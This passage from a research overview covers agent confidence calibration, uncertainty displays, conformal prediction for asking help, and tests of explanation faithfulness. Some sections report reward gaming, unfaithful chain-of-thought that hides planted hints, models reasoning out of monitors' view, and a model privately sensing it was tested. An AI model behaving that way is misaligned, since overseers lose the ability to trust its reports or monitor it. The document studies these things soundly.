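Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that the effect of a tool depends on what it returns. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after training to use it. The table shows its average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three conditions:

| Tool and questions | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
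|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Web search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Running code, AIME 2024 maths | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Running code, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Their explanation is that faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns some text, which the agent mistakes for the answer.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that search makes calibration worse, but these figures cover only wrong answers. Search raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1%. If the model without tools was about as confident in its correct answers as in its wrong ones, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. The trained search agent had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53, or 53 percentage points. Search may therefore have made the agent surer of its mistakes while reducing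 its overconfidence overall.

Training can improve an agent's stated confidence, but a poorly designed reward can also lower its accuracy. One existing formula gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between the confidence and that number. Right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the agent reports zero confidence, so it can avoid losses by giving poor answers with zero confidence. On questions from a dataset not used in training, this reward cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.61 to 0.03, but accuracy fell from 35% to 21%. Xuan and colleagues' version, which gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, reduced the ECE to 0.19 and kept accuracy at 37%. They tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

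### Moving an estimate to a new task or model

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a program to estimate the probability of success from the whole trajectory. It calculates 48 features from the token probabilities, including their values at the first and last steps, their changes between steps and their variation within a step. A logistic regression combines the features into this estimate. The regression needs only a few hundred labelled runs, and on a set of factual questions it was more accurate and more stable than neural networks trained on the same runs.

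On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the version that selects the most useful features had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.45 for the agent's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is harder, it reduced the ECE from 0.66 to 0.03. The AUROC on HLE rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so the program had mainly learned how rarely the agent succeeds there and was only slightly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

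Zhang and colleagues then applied programs trained on one dataset to others:

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE | ECE if trained on the test dataset | AUROC | AUROC if trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

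The last row shows that a program can rank runs well on a new task but be poorly calibrated there. The program trained on MMLU-Pro ranked the HLE runs as well as one trained on HLE, but its estimates of success were far too high, probably because the agent does much better on MMLU-Pro. A program trained on seven datasets had a lower ECE on an eighth, GAIA, than one trained on GAIA (0.12 versus 0.14), but ranked the runs less well (0.65 versus 0.69).

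Changing the model can affect a confidence estimate as much as changing the task. In Bouchard and Chauhan's airline tests, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both succeeded 74% of the time. The researchers asked each model whether its run had succeeded and used the probability it gave to "True" as a confidence score. The AUROC of this score was 0.36 for Qwen and 0.66 for MiniMax. Zhang and colleagues' method improved calibration for six different models, but this doesn't show that a program trained on one model's runs can be used for another.

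A small number of labelled runs from the new task can correct the calibration. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues fitted a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates. With 25 labelled runs, the curve lowered the calibration error in about three-quarters of their trials, and with 200 it almost always did. It couldn't improve the ranking of runs, because it never places a less confident run above a more confident one. For Llama in ALFWorld, whose confidence was higher in the runs that failed, the corrected estimate had an ECE below 0.001 but an AUROC of 0.50, because the correction had made it nearly constant.

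## Telling people how sure an agent is

Suppose the refund agent estimates an 80% chance that a refund is right, and past runs show that its estimates are reliable. The supervisor can use this figure only if it arrives before the money is sent and they can do something other than accept the refund, such as check the order by hand. The agent also has to report the figure in a way the supervisor understands.

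### Forms and timing

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "80% likely to be the right room" | People often misread probabilities |
| Words | "I'm fairly sure it's room 12" | Similar phrases can have very different effects |
| Range | "Nine times out of ten, delivery takes 4 to 9 minutes" | Works only for quantities |
| Picture | A bar for the whole answer, or colour behind doubtful words | Readers may take it as a substitute for checking |
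| List of options | "Room 12 or room 15" | The right option may be missing |
| Stop to ask | "Should I go to room 12 or room 15?" | Work stops until someone answers |

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that even experts often misinterpret numbers and error bars. People tend to prefer words and find them more intuitive, although words are less precise. Pictures can also usefully slow people down. In one study the paper cites, people estimating house prices thought more analytically when a dot plot showed the system's uncertainty.

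A report of uncertainty can prevent a mistake if it comes before the agent acts. During a run, it helps only if someone is watching and can interrupt. Afterwards, it can show which results to check first. The experiments below vary the form of a report much more than its timing, so the choice of timing has to depend mainly on what the reader can still do about a mistake.

An agent can report its confidence at every step or only when confidence falls below a threshold. A warning or confidence figure that is the same for every answer can't help people decide which answers to check.

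### How people read phrases

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

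People's reliance on "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differed by 32 percentage points, though a developer might treat the two phrases as synonyms. "I would answer it's" expresses no particular confidence, yet people relied on it as often as on "fairly sure", so an agent that leaves out its doubts will seem fairly confident. People almost always rejected answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If an agent used this phrase whenever its confidence was 60%, its readers might reject many correct answers.

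It is safer to choose a few phrases, define the range of confidence each one stands for, and test them on the people who will read them.

### What models know and what readers think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's token probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with the model's usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60 compared with about 0.75 to 0.78. The token probabilities therefore contained information about the answers' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

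In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). Readers' confidence followed the wording, as it should, but it also rose with length. It was highest for long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, lower for short ones, and lowest for a bare statement of about nine words. The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement. If an agent writes more when it is struggling, it could therefore seem surest when it is most likely to be wrong.

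Steyvers and colleagues then simulated accurate reports of uncertainty by keeping only the responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's token probabilities. Readers' confidence became better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably, but their answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if the reader has a better source, and most of these readers had no specialist knowledge. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

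### Doubts that prompt people to check

The participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment did have other sources. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes/no medical questions and let them search the internet. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In two of these groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…"). The table shows how often people gave the correct answer:

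| Group | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | 74% | 78% | 65% |

Doubt expressed in the first person significantly improved people's overall accuracy, while the smaller gain from impersonal doubt could be due to chance. But people who saw first-person doubt were less keen to use the system again, and on questions the system got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

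The researchers had placed the doubts at random, so a doubt did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The gain probably came from people being more cautious towards a system that was wrong half the time. Impersonal doubt lowered people's accuracy from 95% to 83% when the AI was right and raised it from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for a system that was right nine times out of ten, adding doubt to every answer would lower people's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Doubts have to be more common on wrong answers than on right ones to be worth expressing.

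Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used a similar design but showed the uncertainty that a model, gpt-4o-mini, had actually produced. They divided 192 people into four groups. One saw no uncertainty, one saw a bar for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a figure for each reasoning step, and one saw colour behind uncertain words. Again, half the AI's answers were wrong:

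| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Bar | 66% | No significant change | No significant change | 62% |
| Diagram of steps | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Coloured words | 73% | No significant change | No significant change | 65% |

The coloured words made people agree with the AI more often, and the diagram made them check less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without other sources, but neither the diagram nor any other display significantly changed the share of correct answers.

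The model's estimates may be part of the problem, since models of this kind are often overconfident. The displays also used different methods of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of the estimates. But a team that had measured only trust or agreement could have mistaken the coloured words for an improvement.

### Asking when several options remain

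An agent can also use its uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. Suppose a user tells the delivery robot to take a parcel to Sam, and two people in the building have that name. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called KnowNo for cases like this. A language model lists possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model answers a multiple-choice question about which is right. Each choice's score is the probability the model assigns to its token.

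*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns such scores into a set of options that will contain the right one at a chosen rate. It needs calibration cases, which are past requests for which someone has identified the right option. Suppose we have nine, and the model gave the right options these scores:

0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.41, 0.25, 0.12.

Let *N* be the number of cases and ε the failure rate we are willing to accept. The threshold is the score in position

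⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

counting from the highest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a success rate of 80%, this is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth score is 0.25. The robot keeps every option that scores at least this much:

| Option | Score | Keep? |
|---|---|---|
| Sam in room 12 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Sam in room 15 | 0.30 | Yes |
| The post room | 0.10 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

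Two options remain, so the robot asks which Sam the user meant. If only one had remained, the robot would have acted on it.

The target determines how often the robot asks. At 70%, the threshold would be the seventh score, 0.41, and the robot would go straight to room 12. At 95%, the formula gives position 10, but there are only nine scores. That target requires at least 19 calibration cases.

### What the guarantee covers

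With an 80% target, the set of options will include the right one for at least 80% of new requests. This is an average over requests like the calibration cases and over the calibration samples we might have collected. With only nine cases, an unlucky sample could push the rate well below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, which gave the guarantee a 99% chance of holding for the particular sample they had.

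The guarantee doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, the robot still met its target of 85%, but it had to ask for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the original model.

In a task with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one calibration case. The task's score is the lowest score among its correct options. If the correct options in a three-step task scored 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the task scores 0.4. The robot applies the resulting threshold at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

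The guarantee no longer holds if new requests differ from the calibration cases, for example because the robot moves to another building, or if the robot switches to a new language model. It also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly and that the robot can carry out the option it chooses. In an office kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.

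An average can also hide a group of cases that always fail. If one parcel in ten is fragile, a robot that meets a 90% target might be right about every ordinary parcel and wrong about every fragile one. The target also doesn't apply separately to the cases in which the robot acts without asking. Suppose it asks about 60 of 100 requests and gets them all right, but acts alone on the other 40 and gets 15 wrong. It has met a target of 85%, but it was right only 63% of the time when it acted alone. Anyone who reports the overall success rate should also report the rate for cases in which the robot acted alone.

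Meeting a guarantee can also require an agent to ask many questions. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, which it only partly knew. With a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. A simpler rule, which added options until their scores reached a fixed total, needed help at 72% of the steps to choose the right plan equally often.

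### When a language-model agent should ask

KnowNo counts all mistakes equally, although a parcel in the wrong room is easier to put right than a payment to the wrong person. If the costs are known, they can set the threshold. Suppose it costs £50 to put a wrong refund right and £2 of staff time to answer a question. With confidence *p*, asking is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*) × 50 > 2,

which means whenever *p* is below 96%. This assumes that the staff answer correctly and that the agent's confidence is calibrated. An overconfident agent would ask too seldom.

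The timing of an agent's questions also matters. Oh and colleagues argue that an agent that is uncertain early in a task should question the user or query a database before it commits to anything. Their example is an agent that books flights and has to decide whether to finalise a reservation or first ask about dates, budget or stopovers. Bouchard and Chauhan mention 2026 work by Suri and colleagues that estimates uncertainty for each parameter of a tool call. With this approach, a refund agent that was sure of the order but not the amount could ask only about the amount.

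Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how often such questions came up in 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The figures don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the agent's questions may have been unnecessary. Anthropic also used its own model, Claude, to classify the reasons for stopping.

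### Too many questions and too little checking

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. New users let it run without these requests in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Approving every step evidently didn't suit many experienced users, though some may simply have adjusted the product to their taste. Experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

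An agent could instead stop only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, so this rule would cause few interruptions.

People may also learn to ignore expressions of doubt, but short experiments can't establish whether they do. The participants in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of risk messages for people seeking health information, saw a message only once. The study measured their trust and their confidence about when to rely on a model, and its authors note that this doesn't show whether they relied on it appropriately. To find out whether a warning keeps working, a developer would have to track for weeks how often people check flagged answers.

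Even a good question can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one sound recommendation and two that each broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that fit that preference but would take two weeks to arrive.

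People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds on average reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%. Part of this difference is reasonable, because their recommendations matched their preferences and gave them less to object to. They also accepted more of the sound recommendations (76% versus 61%). They asked for changes and pointed out the broken requirement for 30% of the faulty recommendations, compared with 38% for the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

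The clearer evidence comes from within the group that answered questions, who pointed out the broken requirement 37% of the time when the assistant hadn't asked about that topic, but only 23% of the time when it had. Being asked about installation seems to have reassured people that the assistant had dealt with it. An agent could counter this by listing the user's requirements beside its recommendation, with evidence that the recommendation meets each one, so that a two-week delivery appears next to the one-week deadline.

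## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

An explanation can reassure people whether or not it is right, just as the assistant's questions did when people were choosing a smart lock. Anyone who produces or buys explanations therefore has to test separately whether an explanation is true of the agent and whether people predict or decide better after reading it.

### Making the change that the explanation names

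Most explanations imply a prediction. If the refund agent refused a refund because the order was more than 30 days old, it should grant the refund for a newer order. We can test this in four steps:

1. Work out from the explanation one change that should alter the agent's behaviour and a similar change that should not.
2. Run the agent many times in the original situation and count how often it repeats the behaviour.
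3. Make each change separately, leave everything else as it was, and count again.
4. Generate the explanation several more times and check whether it still gives the same cause.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had a language model run such tests on surprising answers from other models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B wrote that calling the function randomNum(max, min) as randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The call actually returns numbers from 2 to 11, because the function adds the second number to a random whole number below the first. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names had misled Gemma. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b". The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so the mistake depended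 on the meaning of the names and not on the renaming itself.

A fall from 26 to 1 is clear, but a fall from 18 to 13 could easily be chance. Karvonen and colleagues counted a change as effective only if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective only if it moved the rate by at most 15.

An explanation can fail this test and still be true. Suppose the order is 45 days old, the customer has also used the item, and either fact is enough for a refusal. Making the order newer doesn't change the decision, even though its age is a real reason for the refusal. The tester should remove the other possible reasons before changing the date. Passing the test shows what the behaviour depends on, but not how the model computed it.

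Stability alone is weak evidence, because a program can give the same wrong cause every time. Changing the problem was also the more informative test for Khan's satellite certificates.

### Agreement in the states that matter

Two explanations of an agent often predict the same action in most states. To find out which is true, we have to test them where their predictions differ.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, did this with a simulated rescue team, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, and others explored every room first. GPT-4 had to explain the agents' actions in ambiguous states, where both strategies lead to the same action now but to different actions at the next step. An expert checked how often it identified the right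 strategy:

| What GPT-4 received | Agents that rescue first | Agents that explore first |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| The same, with the path through a decision tree | 90% | 90% |

The decision tree imitated the agent, and the path was the series of tests that led to the action. Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that an agent in a rescue task would rescue people first. If the study had used only agents that did this, the assumption would have looked like knowledge of the agent. Each percentage is based on only 20 states, but the difference between 0% and 90% is too large to be due to chance.

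An explanation can also match an agent's actions less often when something goes wrong, which is when people most need an explanation. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) summarised an agent's policy as a graph of typical situations and actions. The graph matched 63% of the agent's actions in normal runs, but only 43% when an attacker interfered with the agent.

### True but useless, useful but false

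Suppose the delivery robot takes the long corridor whenever the door on the short one is open less than 45% of the time, and the door is usually locked in the morning. Here are two explanations of its choice:

| Explanation | Is it true? | Does it help people predict the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| "The long corridor's Q-value is higher by 0.43." | Yes. Raising the other Q-value by more than 0.43 changes the choice. | No. People don't know the Q-values for the next trip. |
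| "The robot takes the long corridor in the morning." | No. Changing the robot's clock has no effect. | Yes, until someone leaves the door open one morning. |

An explanation can correctly identify an agent's strategy without being a good guide to its next action. When a rescue-first agent was one step from finishing a task, GPT-4's explanations based on the decision path identified its strategy in all 20 states. But when GPT-4 used those explanations to predict the agent's next action, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 65% for explanations based on the task description alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that the path covers only the current decision, so it contains little about what the agent will do after finishing the task.

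In the study by Shefin and colleagues, the graph for one agent with a safety mechanism matched only 34% of its actions, yet people who saw the graph answered 81% of the questions about the agent correctly. The questions were broad, such as whether the agent would reach its goal safely, so a rough idea of its behavior may have been enough to answer them. Participants had also watched videos of the agent, and every group received some kind of explanation, so the study can't show how many questions people could have answered from the videos alone.

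### Explanations that language models write about agents

Explanations written by a language model are the hardest to test, because they read well whether or not they are true. Zhang and colleagues tested their explanations on 29 university students. The students watched part of a run and predicted the agent's next action. They then read an explanation, marked any factual errors or faulty reasoning in it, and predicted again.

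The results are in *odds*, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. With explanations based on the decision path, the odds of a correct prediction were:

- 4.01 times the odds with no explanation
- 14.15 times the odds with explanations based on recorded states and actions
- 18.14 times the odds with the path itself, put into sentences by a template.

If half the students had been right with no explanation, these ratios would mean that 80% were right with the decision-path explanations, 22% with the explanations based on records and 18% with the template. The last two therefore seem to have been worse than no explanation. Students did not predict significantly better with a human expert's explanations than with the decision-path ones.

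The students didn't notice how much the explanations differed in value. They had no significant preference for the decision-path explanations over those based on records. In interviews, some said they knew that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of another agent. The errors they marked had no significant relation to the real errors, but this estimate is very imprecise. Given its standard error, the odds of students marking an explanation could have been anywhere from a quarter to ten times as high when it really contained an error as when it didn't. The study gives developers no reason to rely on readers to catch errors, though it doesn't prove that people can't spot them.

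Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, compared seven language models as explainers. The models explained one agent that balanced a pole on a cart and another that landed a spacecraft, in 15 states for each. The prompt described the task, the state and the action, and listed how much each input had contributed to the decision according to an attribution method. Experts scored *soundness*, which required a correct account of the action's effects and how they served the agent's goal, and *fidelity*, which required the text to mention the inputs that had contributed most. Both scores ran from 0 to 2. These are some of the soundness scores for the spacecraft:

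| Model | One attempt | With critique and revision | After training on 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

The best model of 2024 already had a perfect score, so these tasks would probably be easy for current models. But a perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is true. The fidelity score compares the explanation with a list in the prompt, so a model can earn full marks by repeating a list that is wrong about the agent. If the agent fires the wrong engine by mistake, an honest explanation could score 0 for soundness because it contradicts the agent's goal, while an invented good reason could score 2.

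Belouadah and colleagues also had three language models vote on the scores. The models' vote matched the experts' soundness score exactly in 76% of cases. Automatic scoring makes larger studies more practical, but it has the same flaws as the scale it uses. Neither the experts nor the models changed a state to see whether the agent would act differently.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a figure below 20% for what appears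 to be the same experiment. The exact rate is unclear, but in both accounts the models usually left the hint out.

Models can also write down a mistake and silently correct it, so that the answer is right but doesn't follow from the text. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku made up a plausible derivation for an answer it had been given. Researchers could see this in the model's internal activity but not in its text. Planted hints are artificial, but Karvonen and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without them.

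*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes three requirements, which we can apply to the refund agent:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning should determine the decision. Someone who read only the reasoning should be able to tell whether the agent granted the refund.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning should contain everything in the prompt that affected the decision. If we keep the reasoning fixed and change the customer's name, the decision should stay the same.
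- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning should change the decision. If we replace "45 days old" with "20 days old" in the reasoning and the agent still refuses, it probably wasn't using that step.

Reasoning is more trustworthy when the model couldn't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, and evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between correct answers and faithful reasoning, although reasoning tended to be less faithful to the answer when the model was less certain of it.

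Newer models may be harder to check in this way. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which translates the activity into text. The researchers used it to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so, although the tool's training does not explicitly reward faithful text.

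Such tools should also be tested for usefulness. Karvonen and colleagues asked a language model to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with output from three tools that read the other model's internal activity than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never mentioned that the first led to the second. All the causes in this test were features of the prompt, so the tools might do better on other questions.

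### When explanations improve decisions

Dorsch and Moll (2025) reviewed work on explainable reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measured whether people's decisions improved. The study of demonstrations chosen from a model of the observer's beliefs showed that ratings are a poor substitute for measuring this. Confidence can also be misplaced. When Shefin and colleagues showed people only estimates of risk and reward for individual states, the share who picked the safer of two agents ranged from 40% to 93%, depending on which safety mechanism the safer agent had. When only 40% picked the safer agent, which is worse than guessing, 53% still reported high confidence.

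The main danger is *over-reliance*, which means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong. To detect it, a study has to report separately how often people accept right and wrong outputs. Suppose explanation A makes people readier to accept everything, while explanation B helps them tell right from wrong. A good decision is to accept a right output or reject a wrong one:

| | Accept right outputs | Accept wrong outputs | Good decisions if the agent is right 80% of the time | Good decisions if it is right 50% of the time |
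|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 68% | 65% |
| Explanation A | 85% | 60% | 76% | 62.5% |
| Explanation B | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

When an agent is usually right, explanation A appears to improve people's decisions, even though they accept 50% more wrong outputs than they did without it. The same explanation makes decisions worse when the agent is right only half the time.

In several of the studies described earlier, features such as coloured words or longer explanations increased people's trust or agreement without improving their decisions. Other explanations did help, such as the generated images for the coffee-making agent and the rules named in the Sudoku warnings.

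The helpful explanations gave people a specific fact they lacked that settled the question, such as which object had moved. Colour and extra text did not give people an independent way to check the answer. The fact also has to be relevant to the decision. Huber and colleagues' counterfactual images helped people identify what *Pac-Man* agents were pursuing, but did not help them choose the agent that would survive longer. This pattern is a reasonable guess, because the studies differ in their tasks and participants and nobody has tested it directly.

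### Letting people ask their own questions

An interactive tool lets people look for the fact they need. With *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), users of a driving simulation describe how a video clip should start and end and what should happen in between, and the program finds matching clips of the agent.

Thirteen graduate students looked for a planted fault using either this interactive tool or a fixed set of clips. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to crash. Four of the eight students with the tool named the exact trigger, compared with one of the five with fixed clips. Four of those five had included the right trigger among their guesses before the search, but three later rejected it for a vaguer answer. The tool may therefore help people test an idea more than it helps them think of one, though the groups are too small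 to be sure.

In a separate usability study with 38 people who had no special training, two misunderstandings caused about 90% of the wrong answers. Some people confused being behind a car with having a car behind them, and others ignored the condition on the middle of the clip. People rated the tool's efficiency as neutral, and several found the instructions too long. They wanted fewer options, but they also asked to specify speed and distance, which would add options.

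Letting users type requests in their own words would avoid the menus, but Amitai and colleagues found in early tests that requests such as "The Frog can jump longer" were too ambiguous to search for. Search results can also mislead. One student hoped to see the agent fail to reach lane 1, and asked for clips that ended there. The program returns only clips that match the request, so it would have left out every such failure.

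### A checklist for reading a study

- Did the researchers make the change that the explanation names, and also a control change that should have had no effect?
- Did they repeat the unchanged case often enough to rule out chance?
- Do they report agreement separately for dangerous and ambiguous states?
- Did they compare the explanation with the agent's behaviour, or only with information in the explainer's prompt?
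- Did people have to predict or decide something new? In Boggess and colleagues' study of decentralised policies, participants could copy some answers from the explanation.
- Did one group receive no explanation?
- Do the results show how often people accepted wrong outputs as well as right ones?
- Could the participants check the agent's work as well as its real users can?
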